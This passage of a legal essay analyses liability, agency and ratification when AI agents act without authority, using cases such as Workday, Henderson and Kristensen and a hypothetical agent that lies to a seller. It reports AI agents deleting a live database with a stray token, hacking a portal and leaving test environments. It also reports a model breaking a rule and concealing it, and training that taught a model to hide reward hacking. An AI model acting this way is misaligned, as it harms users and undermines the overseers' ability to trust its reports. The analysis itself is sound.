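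The claim against Air Canada succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on and is harmed by. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It did not hold that the chatbot's answer had become a term of the ticket contract. Another company might therefore defend itself by proving that it had tested and monitored its chatbot carefully, but this might not help if a court treated the answer as a contractual promise. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts.

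California has ruled out the same excuse by statute. Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system, PYMNTS reports in *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). If they are sued over harm from the system, they cannot argue that the AI caused it autonomously.

Under AB 316, the injured person still has to prove a legal claim. The defendant keeps its other defenses and can offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or companies. If a firm's AI agent deletes a customer's files, the firm cannot argue that the software acted by itself, but it can try to show that the files were already unusable, that no reasonable company would have foreseen the deletion, or that the developer was partly to blame.

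A company that cannot argue "the AI did it autonomously" may still use the foreseeability defense to argue "nobody could have predicted that the AI would do it", and a judge will have to separate the two. The statute refers to harm, which fits an injury claim better than a dispute over whether an order formed a contract. Article 10 of the UNCITRAL model law fits contract disputes better. Under it, using an automated system does not by itself excuse a party from the consequences of breaking a legal rule, and the guide extends this to breaking a contract.

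Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made a similar argument about public enforcement at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026. He was answering a question about OpenAI's disclosure to Australia that one of its agents had hacked a government health portal. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Ferguson promised to resist "anthropomorphizing" AI tools as things that "break loose" and have "wills and desires of their own". He added, "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

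Ferguson also claimed that in many supposed cases of rogue AI, audit trails showed someone had instructed the agents to do what they did. His legal argument does not depend on this being true of every incident, but his hammer comparison is much more persuasive when it is.

The remarks are not law. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) calls them an "enforcement instinct" with no rule, statute or court holding behind them. It also notes that Ferguson has taken a narrow view of developers' liability. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He thought a company selling a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer would use it illegally. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

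The Austin remarks nevertheless came during a period of active enforcement. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan describes reports that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The investigation reportedly covers safety controls on AI agents and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments.

Companies have a better chance of disowning an AI agent's act when the law requires intent. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to AI agents. Ohm agreed that the agents do not act independently of their creators. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers only intentional access, and a company may have intended only to run a test, so attributing the software's act to the company does not prove that the company intended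 the access.

### A vendor ran the system

A company might also argue that it only sold the software and that its customers are responsible for the results. Workday, which sells hiring software, argued this in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, a case in the federal trial court for northern California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday and was repeatedly rejected. He alleged that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

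Federal employment statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin held in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was an agent of its customers, because they had delegated their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates to it. According to the law firm Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the ruling depended heavily on how much of the decision Workday's AI allegedly automated. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and the theory that Workday was an employment agency, according to Midpage's summary of the case.

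The alleged agent in the ruling is Workday, a corporation that can owe duties and pay damages, although some accounts describe the ruling as treating the AI tool itself as an agent. The decision is therefore consistent with treating the software as a tool. It also does not excuse the employers, because a vendor's liability as an agent generally adds a defendant without releasing the employer that delegated the work.

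In May 2025 Lin preliminarily allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join. Workday had speculated that the group might number "hundreds of millions". People of Color in Tech (2026) quotes Lin's reply that widespread alleged discrimination "is not a basis for denying notice" to those applicants. Workday denies the allegations and has stressed that the ruling was procedural.

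In March 2026 Lin again let the age claims proceed but dismissed claims under California's employment discrimination statute and the federal disability statute, according to MLex's *Workday partly loses bid to dismiss US discrimination claims* (2026). On June 22 she allowed revised California claims. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the applicants had adequately connected their claims to California by alleging that Workday designs and operates the tools there.

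Lin also refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether job applicants can bring "disparate impact" claims under the federal age statute, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* reported on July 6. Such claims challenge a practice that disadvantages a protected group, intentionally or not. These rulings determine which allegations can go forward, but they do not establish that Workday's tools discriminated or that Workday was its customers' agent.

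### The company had forbidden the act

None of these decisions concerned an automated system that broke an express prohibition. State Farm used its computer to reinstate policies, and B2C2 used its program to quote prices. Air Canada's chatbot came closer because it contradicted the airline's policy, but the tribunal did not find that the airline had instructed it to avoid the subject. Workday's customers allegedly wanted its tools to screen applicants. In the Ninth Circuit's decision on Perplexity's shopping assistant, users had requested the shopping.

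AI agents make the missing case more likely, because a user can give them a rule in plain English that they then fail to follow. Brinsa describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent working in a test environment had a problem with its login credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database, which took about nine seconds. The backups were stored close enough to be lost too.

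PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, so Ferguson's account of tools that follow instructions does not fit the incident well. But the agent stayed within the access it had, since the token worked and the cloud platform did not ask for confirmation. The company could truthfully tell an injured customer that it had prohibited the deletion, but the customer could reply that the company had left the software able to carry it out.

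UETA has no exception for acts that a company forbade its system to take. A company could argue that UETA's drafters had simpler programs in mind, and in their comments they did assume that software can act only within "the technical strictures of its preset programming". But they also foresaw AI that might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. They did not say whether that should make users more or less responsible.

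The seller has the better argument under the current text. The drafters held the user responsible because a tool has no will of its own, and a written rule in a prompt does not give it one. If the software was technically able to place an order, it was still operating within its programming in the sense the drafters meant. The user could have removed the payment card or capped the account, while the seller could not see the prompt.

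Cases about human agents support the same conclusion. The engineer in the 1853 railroad case had disobeyed an express order, and the Supreme Court held that this did not protect the railroad from liability. That rule depends on employment, so it does not apply directly to software. But it would be odd if a company could escape responsibility for a forbidden act more easily when a machine did it than when an employee did.

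The UNCITRAL model law gives the company a slightly better argument. Article 7 attributes an action to the person who uses the system "for that purpose", so the company could argue that it used its AI agent to buy laptops, not service plans. This would be difficult to argue because, according to the guide, the test is objective and the user need not know about individual operations.

An express ban would be useful evidence under article 8 that the firm did not expect the purchase. But the test is what the firm could reasonably have expected, and a firm that has seen its AI agent ignore earlier instructions could reasonably expect it to do so again. The firm would also have to show that the seller knew or should have known that the firm did not expect the purchase.

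A prohibition is more useful against a negligence claim like Moffatt's. A company that told its chatbot not to discuss refunds, tested whether the rule worked and corrected failures would have evidence of reasonable care. An untested instruction would be much weaker evidence. Under AB 316, the prohibition could even weaken the company's argument that the harm was unforeseeable, because people usually forbid things they think might happen.

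In a contract dispute, the company's best chance is to show that the seller knew about the ban. Suppose the firm's purchasing account shows every seller the words "laptops only", and the seller's system adds the $6,000 plan at the AI agent's request. A reasonable seller would not take that request as the firm's consent, so the firm could refuse the plan even if the AI agent was the firm's tool. The seller would then have to argue that the firm agreed to the plan later, when its manager accepted the delivery.

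## When does accepting the result ratify the unauthorized act?

A principal can accept the result of an unauthorized act without ratifying the act. Under §§ 4.01 to 4.06 of the Third Restatement, ratification has five requirements, which a court can check in this order:

1. Whoever acted was the principal's agent or purported to be (§ 4.03).
2. The principal showed that it agreed to the act, either by saying so or through conduct that "justifies a reasonable assumption" of consent (§ 4.01).
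3. The principal knew the material facts, or chose to go ahead while aware that it did not know them (§ 4.06).
4. The principal had the legal capacity to ratify (§ 4.04).
5. The principal ratified in time (§ 4.05).

If any of these is missing, there is no ratification. If a court treats an AI agent as a tool, a ratification claim could fail at the first step, unless an employee or vendor used the software while acting for the principal.

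### Consent and fairness

DeMott explains these rules as a compromise. A principal should answer only for acts it really consented to, but letting it ratify whenever and however it liked would be unfair to third parties.

The consent must be fairly specific. A principal can give an agent authority in general terms before the agent acts, but according to DeMott, an open-ended approval that doesn't identify the agent's conduct is not an effective ratification. An email saying "whatever the purchasing agent did last month is fine" would be weak evidence that a manager had ratified the laptop order. This is compatible with the rule on willful ignorance, because a manager can take a risk on details of the order they haven't checked but still has to know which order they are approving.

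Fairness matters because ratification resembles a free option. Suppose an AI agent orders laptops at $940 each without authority. If the market price rises to $1,100, the firm can ratify the order and hold the seller to $940. If the price falls to $800, the firm can repudiate the order and buy elsewhere. Meanwhile, the seller thinks it has a sale and may turn other buyers away.

Legal systems limit this advantage in different ways. In the United States, § 4.05 lets the third party withdraw before the principal ratifies and bars a ratification that comes too late to be fair to the third party. English law doesn't allow withdrawal, because a later ratification takes effect from the date of the agent's act. In Germany, the third party can demand an answer from the principal, and two weeks of silence count as a refusal. The model contract rules of UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental body that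 works on private law, let the third party set a reasonable deadline for ratification. Under the same rules, a third party that neither knew nor should have known about the lack of authority can also refuse to be bound, if it does so before the principal ratifies.

These limits protect a third party from a principal that wants the deal. But DeMott notes that in US cases the party claiming ratification is almost always the third party. US courts also use ratification to hold principals liable for agents' torts, which can include punitive damages, while most of the other systems she compares seem to use it only for contracts. The rules that protect the principal's consent, especially the knowledge requirement, therefore matter most in US disputes.

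Capacity is seldom a problem, but it can be for a new company. Under § 4.04, the principal must have existed when the agent acted. If a founder's AI agent orders laptops for a company that is registered a week later, the company cannot ratify the order, although it can make a new agreement with the seller. An individual needs capacity only when ratifying, so someone who was 17 when the agent made a purchase could ratify it at 18. English and Scots law require capacity both when the agent acts and when the principal ratifies.

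A company also has to ratify through someone with power to approve the transaction. A receptionist who signs for fifty boxes does not commit the company to the terms of the order. A manager who accepts them probably does, if the manager had authority to place the same order.

### What counts as assent

Courts look for an outward sign that the principal made a choice. In one of the Restatement's examples, a used-car dealer's salesperson, who has no authority to speak publicly for the business, defames a competitor on television. The dealer ratifies the defamation by congratulating the salesperson on the appearance, even without explicitly agreeing to be liable.

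In the United States, a principal can ratify an act without telling the third party. DeMott points out that internal records may prove that the principal consented, and that the principal would have an unfair advantage if it could avoid being bound by keeping its decision private. An internal message such as "Great price, let's keep them" could be enough if the manager who wrote it knew how the AI agent got the price. Dutch law requires the principal to notify the third party, while German law accepts notice to either the third party or the agent.

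A principal can also ratify an act without benefiting from it. Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, which reproduces California's standard jury instruction, quotes an appeal in which employers argued that the jury should have been told that ratification requires a benefit to the employer and actual knowledge of the wrongful conduct. The appeals court found no error in the instruction the jury had received.

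Silence can sometimes show assent too, if the principal has reason to know that others will take it that way.

### Keeping a benefit

Keeping what an agent obtained is good evidence of assent, because a principal who objected would usually try to give it back. But the principal may not know where the benefit came from, or may have a separate right to it.

In *Botticello v. Stefanovicz* (1979), the Connecticut Supreme Court considered a principal who lacked full knowledge of the deal. Mary and Walter Stefanovicz each owned a half interest in a farm. Anthony Botticello wanted to buy it, and Mary told Walter that she would never sell for less than $85,000. Walter then leased the farm to Botticello with an option to buy. Botticello dealt only with Walter and did not know that Mary owned half.

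Mary received some of the proceeds, but according to Casebriefs' *Botticello v. Stefanovicz*, this did not ratify the agreement because she did not know the money came from a lease with an option to buy. Walter did not become her agent through their marriage, their joint ownership or her willingness to sell at $85,000. LexPlug's *Botticello v. Stefanovicz* adds that, under the decision, ratification also required Walter to have purported to act on Mary's behalf. The Connecticut Court of Appeals (1999) later quoted the case as requiring an intent to ratify and "full knowledge of all the material circumstances."

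A company using AI agents can easily be in Mary's position. Its finance department might notice that purchasing costs fell by 8 percent without knowing that one of the discounts came from an agent's lie. By analogy with *Botticello*, the company would not ratify the lie by enjoying the savings.

In the Colorado Court of Appeals' *George J. Siener v. Joyce Zeff* (2008), the principal, Siener, knew much more. He had been hurt in a car accident, and his attorney sued the other driver. Without asking Siener, the attorney settled the claim with the driver's insurer for $25,000, cashed the check and disappeared with the money. Siener found out from the insurer. He then applied for and received $25,000 from a Colorado fund that compensates clients of dishonest attorneys.

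About a year later, Siener hired a new attorney and revived the lawsuit. The defendants argued that he had ratified the settlement by taking the fund's money, by basing his application on the settlement, and by failing to repudiate it. The trial court agreed that taking the money ratified the settlement and dismissed the case without a trial.

The appeals court reversed. The defendants had to prove that Siener knew the material facts, and the court found the evidence too ambiguous to show that he had made an informed choice to settle. He had written in his application that he never agreed to the amount, and he later told the court that he saw the payment as a penalty against his attorney. He had no lawyer when he applied, and neither the fund's rules nor the agreement he signed warned him that taking the money might end his case.

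The court ruled that if the trial court decided Siener had not ratified the settlement, he could continue his case only by putting the $25,000 in escrow. If he then won nothing, the insurer would get the money. If he won more than $25,000, he would keep the $25,000 and the insurer would owe him only the rest.

*Siener* can support a broad or a narrow rule. The court wrote that a principal must know that accepting the benefit "constitutes ratification," which would require some knowledge of the law as well as the facts. DeMott reads the case more narrowly, to mean that a principal must consent to something specific, and that taking money from the fund was not clearly consent to the settlement. Her reading fits § 4.06 better, since that section concerns material facts. On either reading, a firm that accepts laptops from the seller would have a weaker case than Siener. It receives the goods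 directly under the disputed contract, and a court would be less willing to excuse a business for not knowing it could object.

Clients can ratify a settlement they never authorized if they understand what they are accepting. *Client May Ratify An Unauthorized Settlement Unless It Was Not Truly Voluntary* describes *Chong v. Mardirossian Akaragian LLP*, which a California appeals court decided in January 2026. The clients could have rescinded the settlement but ratified it, so they owed their former attorneys a fee. The result might have been different if they had acted under duress or to limit a loss. *Ratifying Settlement After Firing Lawyers Still Obligates Client to Pay Contingency Fee* reports that the settlement was worth more than $6 million, that the clients fully knew its terms, and that the attorneys' share was more than $2.7 million.

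A principal who ratifies an act can also lose a claim against the agent. In *Rakestraw v. Rodrigues* (1972), a jury awarded a woman $30,000 over a loan that involved forgeries of her signature. The California Supreme Court held that she had ratified the forgeries, which released the man she had sued. A firm has no such claim against a program, but it might have one against a vendor that acted as the firm's agent in running the program.

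### Henderson and the debt collectors

The Ninth Circuit's *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds* (2019) concerned a company that allegedly ratified the conduct of debt collectors it had not hired directly. United Student Aid Funds (USA Funds) guaranteed student loans and took ownership of them when borrowers defaulted. It hired Navient to service the loans, and Navient hired the collectors.

Shyriaa Henderson had stopped repaying her loans, and five collection companies called her. She said that from 2009 they called every 30 to 40 minutes on a number she had not provided in connection with the loans. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) generally prohibits autodialed or prerecorded calls to a cell phone without the person's consent. Debt collectors may autodial numbers that the borrower gave the lender. They may also search for the borrower's other numbers, which is called skip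 tracing, but autodialing a number found that way can break the law.

USA Funds had no contract with the collectors, but it could see Navient's daily, weekly and monthly reports on their performance. It also audited the collectors every year, mainly on borrowers' repayment options. The audits were not designed to check compliance with the TCPA, but according to the majority, those from 2000, 2009 and 2010 each found that collectors had called numbers without consent. USA Funds noted "improper collection practices" and recommended "corrective action." Navient kept using the collectors, and USA Funds did not object. USA Funds also knew that collectors working on its loans had been sued over their calls.

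USA Funds could not fire a collector itself, but it could ask Navient to replace one, and it could have fired Navient. The majority wrote that USA Funds had directed Navient to fire collectors that performed poorly, but had not done so for collectors whose calls might be illegal.

The trial court granted USA Funds summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. The Ninth Circuit reversed by two votes to one. It held that a reasonable jury could find that USA Funds had ratified the calls, but it did not find USA Funds liable. The court viewed the evidence in the light most favorable to Henderson, as courts must at summary judgment.

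USA Funds argued that it had nothing to ratify because the collectors were not its agents. Judge Dorothy Nelson, writing for the majority, answered that ratification can create an agency relationship if the person who acted pretended to be an agent. The collectors told borrowers they were calling about a loan owned by USA Funds. They also negotiated, postponed and accepted payments without needing its approval.

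On May 6, 2019, the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear *Henderson* and amended this part of the opinion. An earlier decision, *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), had seemed to require an existing agency relationship for ratification. The amended opinion distinguished *Batzel* because that case applied California law, while *Henderson* applied federal common law. A claimant who relies on state law may therefore find it harder to use ratification against a company that never hired the person who acted.

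The majority cited USA Funds' silence and its continued acceptance of loan payments as evidence of assent, then considered two ways to satisfy the knowledge requirement.

The first was actual knowledge, which a jury can infer from circumstantial evidence. USA Funds knew that autodialing and skip tracing were both common in debt collection, and its audits had found calls that might have combined them. The majority contrasted this with *Hodgin v. UTC* (2018), a Fourth Circuit case in which manufacturers of home security systems investigated complaints about their retailers' telemarketing and eventually ended their agreements with the offending retailers.

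The second was willful ignorance. The majority thought USA Funds knew enough that a reasonable person would have investigated, even if it did not know that the calls were illegal. The majority also saw signs that USA Funds had set up its collection system to avoid finding out. USA Funds gave Navient general instructions, set no performance standards, did not monitor skip tracing and forwarded borrowers' complaints to Navient.

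The opinion says that USA Funds received no information about the collectors' calling practices, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with its finding that USA Funds reviewed their calling notes when it had "an issue" with those practices. Perhaps USA Funds asked for the notes only when a problem came up. A jury could see that as ordinary delegation or as a deliberate effort not to know.

### Judge Bybee's dissent

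Judge Jay Bybee thought the evidence showed that USA Funds was trying to stop improper calls. It required Navient and its vendors to follow federal law, took complaints by phone and email, and reported problems for Navient to correct. Navient sometimes responded by withholding payment from a collector, suspending it or sending it less work.

He also thought the audits proved much less than the majority claimed. The 2010 audit recorded a call to "an incorrect phone number," which might simply have been a wrong number. The 2000 audit found repeated calls to a number that did not belong to the borrower. Nobody had asked the USA Funds manager who testified about these audits whether the numbers came from skip tracing. The manager knew of no complaint about autodialing on a USA Funds loan apart from Henderson's.

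On willful ignorance, Bybee saw no evidence that Navient had ignored USA Funds' recommendations or that USA Funds had reason to think so. He accepted that USA Funds might have been trying to shield itself from the "dark underbelly" of debt collection. But he argued that ratification becomes strict liability if knowing about violations in the industry is enough to make a company liable even after it takes corrective action.

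Bybee has the better argument on actual knowledge, since two reports of wrong numbers are weak evidence of how collectors found or dialed them. The majority has a stronger case for willful ignorance, because a similar finding came up nine years later and USA Funds could have asked Navient whether it had fixed the earlier problem. Judges usually let a jury decide questions like whether USA Funds needed to ask or could rely on Navient after reporting the problem.

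The decision also affects companies that monitor AI agents. If an audit finds that an AI agent lied to a seller, the report becomes evidence of what the company knew. But the majority also counted the absence of monitoring against USA Funds. A company is better protected if it audits and then acts on the results, just as the manufacturers in *Hodgin* acted on complaints.

### Why accepting leads was not enough in Kristensen

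A year before *Henderson*, a different Ninth Circuit panel rejected a ratification claim in *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018). In December 2011, Flemming Kristensen received a text message offering a loan of up to $5,000. It came from AC Referral, one of thousands of marketers that Click Media paid to find borrowers. Click Media supplied the customer leads to LeadPile, which sold them to three payday lenders.

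Kristensen sued LeadPile, Click Media and the lenders, but not AC Referral. He argued that the defendants had ratified the illegal texts by accepting the leads without investigating how AC Referral obtained them.

The claim against the lenders and LeadPile failed because AC Referral was not their agent and had not claimed to be. It had no contract with any of them and had not heard of them before the lawsuit. There was therefore no act for them to ratify, however much they benefited. The debt collectors in *Henderson*, by contrast, had told borrowers whose loans they were collecting.

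AC Referral was Click Media's agent, so the claim against Click Media depended on what Click Media knew. Their contract allowed text-message marketing and required AC Referral to comply with the TCPA. Kristensen argued that these terms should have prompted Click Media to check whether AC Referral was complying. The court disagreed because it considered texting "an otherwise commonplace marketing activity" and not a red flag.

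Click Media contacted AC Referral about allegedly illegal texts in April 2012 and March 2013. The court disregarded both contacts because the lawsuit covered only texts sent between December 5, 2011 and January 11, 2012. This is a little surprising, since ratification always comes after the act, and a principal can learn the truth later and still choose to keep the benefit. But in its short opinion, the court didn't address whether Click Media kept any benefit from the texts in the lawsuit after it learned of possible violations.

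By analogy, a firm doesn't have to investigate every discount merely because it knows its AI agent negotiates with sellers. General knowledge that AI agents sometimes lie probably doesn't require it to investigate either. The majority in *Henderson* relied on knowledge of common industry practices, but only together with audit findings about the company's own collectors.

### What a jury would hear

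A jury might never learn about willful ignorance from the standard instructions. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* (2025), a model instruction for civil trials, holds a principal liable if it made a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the acts with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events." A jury that took these words literally could find that USA Funds suspected illegal calls but chose not to ask, and so did not ratify them.

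The comment to the instruction cites Ninth Circuit decisions from 1963 and 1974, and the 1974 decision quotes the superseded 1958 Restatement. The comment does not mention *Henderson* or *Kristensen*, although the committee revised the instruction in March 2025. Even the 1958 Restatement generally protected a principal who lacked the facts only if the principal did not know that facts were missing.

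*Henderson* should prevail over the model instruction where they conflict, because published decisions bind trial judges in the circuit and model instructions do not. A claimant with evidence of willful ignorance should therefore ask for a modified instruction based on § 4.06. The principal's lawyers will probably prefer the model wording, and a claimant who doesn't object may lose on a point that *Henderson* would have allowed the jury to consider.

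Willful ignorance requires a choice, which suggests that the principal must realize it lacks information. But comment d to § 4.06 allows a factfinder to infer that choice when the principal knew facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. If courts draw that inference automatically, a merely careless principal will be liable for ratification. Under the comment, however, a factfinder "may" draw the inference but does not have to, so a jury could still believe a manager who says they overlooked the warning.

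### Three managers and fifty laptops

Suppose a court treats the firm's AI agent as its legal agent. If the manager sees the $6,000 service plan on the invoice and pays in full, the firm has probably ratified the plan. If the manager sees only the laptop boxes, accepting them is weak evidence that the firm approved the plan. Whether the firm can keep the laptops without the plan is a separate question.

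The AI agent's lie that the firm was a school is a harder case, because the invoice may not show it. Whether accepting the delivery ratifies the lie depends on what the manager knew at the time.

In the first version, the manager has read the AI agent's message to the seller and accepts the laptops anyway. This is ratification even under the model instruction. The manager's private disapproval of the lie doesn't change this, because courts judge assent by outward conduct. Under a comment to § 4.07, a principal who ratifies a contract is also responsible for unauthorized statements that induced the other side to agree. The seller could therefore seek to cancel the sale or recover the $5,500 discount. It could also accuse the firm of fraud, since someone with authority knew about the lie and took advantage of it.

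In the second version, the manager hasn't seen the message, but the invoice says "education pricing." The manager knows the firm is not a school, wonders what happened, and signs without asking. In a similar example from the Restatement, which the Ninth Circuit summarized in *Kristensen*, a customer writes to a company that it is increasing its order because of a new return policy and better product quality. The company knows neither exists but ratifies the contract anyway, so it takes the risk that its agent lied to the customer.

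The firm has probably taken the same risk. Under the model instruction it could argue that the manager never had full knowledge, but the seller has a good answer in *Henderson*. The seller's case would be even stronger if the manager could have found the message in a minute.

The wording of the invoice matters more than whether the manager felt uneasy. Sellers commonly discount large orders, so if the invoice shows only a price about 10 percent below list, a court could treat that price like the text-message marketing in *Kristensen*, even if the deal seemed too good to the manager. The case would be closer to *Henderson* if an earlier audit had shown that the AI agent lied to get discounts.

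In the third version, the invoice lists a "volume discount," and nothing else suggests a problem. Accepting the laptops does not ratify the lie, because the manager neither knows about it nor realizes that any information is missing. The seller has to prove otherwise, and evidence of what the manager saw could decide the case.

The firm may still be unable to keep the discount. The seller can argue that the AI agent had apparent authority to describe the firm, or that the false statement entitles the seller to cancel the sale whether or not anyone ratified the statement. If the seller calls the next day to ask for proof that the firm is a school, the manager has a reason to investigate. Keeping the laptops at $940 after that call could ratify the false statement, even though accepting the delivery did not.

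## What does a person know when approving an AI agent's work?

The three managers all accepted the laptops, but they knew different things about the AI agent's lie. What a manager knows depends on what the software displays and how much of it they read. A manager might see only the finished work, read the AI agent's summary, have a full log but not read it, or approve each action in advance.

No US court appears to have applied § 4.06's knowledge requirement to someone overseeing an AI agent. Everything in this table is therefore inferred from cases about human agents, and applies only if a court would let a principal ratify what the software did.

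| What the overseer has | What a court could infer | What could change the inference |
|---|---|---|
| The finished output | The overseer knows what the output reveals, but little about how the AI agent produced it | Something odd in the output, such as "education pricing" on an invoice |
| The AI agent's summary | The overseer knows what the summary includes, but not what it omits | A gap the overseer noticed, or earlier summaries they knew were wrong |
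| A full log, unread | The overseer does not know what is in the log | A warning sign that would lead a reasonable person to open it |
| A prompt before each action | The overseer authorized what the prompt displayed | A prompt too vague or technical to convey what would happen |

### Seeing only the output

A principal who sees only the result may not know there is anything to ratify. According to Page, in *The Law Of Contracts*, a principal who delivers goods under a contract made by its agent does not ratify the contract unless the principal knew about it. But a principal who takes the money from a sale does ratify the sale if the principal had no reason to think the money came from anything else. A manager who sees fifty new laptops can tell that the firm bought them, but can't tell from the boxes that the AI agent claimed the firm was a school.

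South African law protects the principal more. As DeMott explains, a silent principal there ratifies an act only if its conduct has no other reasonable interpretation. A firm that simply started using the laptops could say it thought it had bought them properly.

### Relying on the AI agent's summary

A manager usually learns more from an AI agent's summary than from its output, but the agent decides what the summary includes. Agency law sets conditions on consent based on an agent's own account. Under § 8.06, as described in Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine*, a principal's consent excuses an agent's breach of duty only if the agent acted in good faith and disclosed the material facts, including facts it should have known would affect the principal's judgment.

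Section 8.06 governs disputes between principal and agent, so it would not bind the laptop seller. But § 4.06 probably leads to a similar result. If the summary says "negotiated a discount to $940" and omits the lie, the manager is in much the same position as one whose invoice lists only a "volume discount".

The manager's ignorance may not matter if the seller relied on the manager's apparent approval. DeMott notes that under § 4.08, a person who appears to have ratified an act may be unable to deny the ratification later if a third party reasonably relied on that appearance and was worse off as a result. A manager who reads the summary and emails the seller "we stand by this order" could therefore commit the firm to the service plan, even if the summary omitted the plan.

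AI agents sometimes leave out things their users would want to know. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a forum post, describes a test of an agent from an official Kaggle and Google tutorial. When a tool gave an unexpected response, the model noted in its written reasoning that a rule in its instructions applied and that it could comply by refusing. It broke the rule anyway and concealed this in its answer to the user. The test shows that this can happen without an attack on the system, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

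Google has published numbers on a related problem, reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized shortcuts in the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety card. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related terms in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

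In a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty had taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts.

Google measured the text a model writes while working on a problem, not the report it gives a user afterwards. A model can discuss a shortcut in its reasoning and then omit it from the report, as Gemini 3 did in the tutorial test, so the 36.4% figure is not the rate at which AI agents hide things from users. The figure does suggest that a manager who reads both the reasoning and the report could still miss a shortcut. Anthropic also treats written reasoning cautiously in its own research, because it may not accurately show why a model acted. A record of what the AI agent did, such as the messages it sent, is better evidence than either the reasoning or the report.

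AI agents may be leaving fewer shortcuts out of their summaries, because newer models seem to take fewer of them. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. However, a lower rate of cheating does not measure how often they disclose the cheating that remains. Better models could also help a principal in court, since relying on a summary is more reasonable when the software has been accurate before.

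### Leaving the log unread

*Henderson* is the closest ruling on a principal that had records but may not have read them. The Ninth Circuit noted in its account of the facts that USA Funds had access to reports and calling notes on the debt collectors. But the court did not cite that access as a reason a jury could find willful ignorance, and it did not hold that access to a report amounts to knowing its contents.

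By analogy, a firm does not know everything in its AI agent's log just because it keeps one. A log for a long task can run to thousands of lines, and people delegate work partly to avoid following every step. The log matters more once the manager has a reason to check it, such as "education pricing" on the invoice. Without a log, the manager would have had to ask the seller or reconstruct the negotiation, and a jury might be more forgiving of a manager who did not investigate.

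### Approving each action

Approving an action in advance is authorization, so the rules on ratification do not directly apply. This usually leaves the principal worse off, because authority given in advance can be general and does not require knowing the details of each deal. A manager who clicks "approve" on a $53,000 order has authorized it, whether or not they noticed the service plan listed in the prompt. If the software is a tool, the click is part of how the firm placed the order.

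It is harder to tell what the manager authorized when the prompt was vague. Suppose it reads "Send reply to seller?" and does not display the reply, which falsely claims that the firm is a school. The manager has authorized a reply, but probably not a false one, and that may not protect the firm. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, explains that a principal who lets an agent make statements about a sale is responsible for false ones too, even if the principal proves that the agent had permission to make only true statements.

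The best evidence on how people use such prompts comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming. It originally asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an early Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of prompts. By August 2026, they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

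Careful users could also approve 97% of commands, since most of the commands are probably safe. But the same users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they read a proposal for a whole task more critically than a request to run one command. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned the permission prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

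Anthropic also ran a controlled study to find out whether people notice a dangerous request. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

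Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature in which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only six commands that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943, or just under 90%. Human review might add more if people saw fewer prompts and took each one more seriously, but the study did not test that.

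The study has some weaknesses. Anthropic sells the product and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment, where they did not risk losing their own files, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Recognizing a dangerous command takes technical knowledge, so a purchasing manager might do better at spotting a wrong price.

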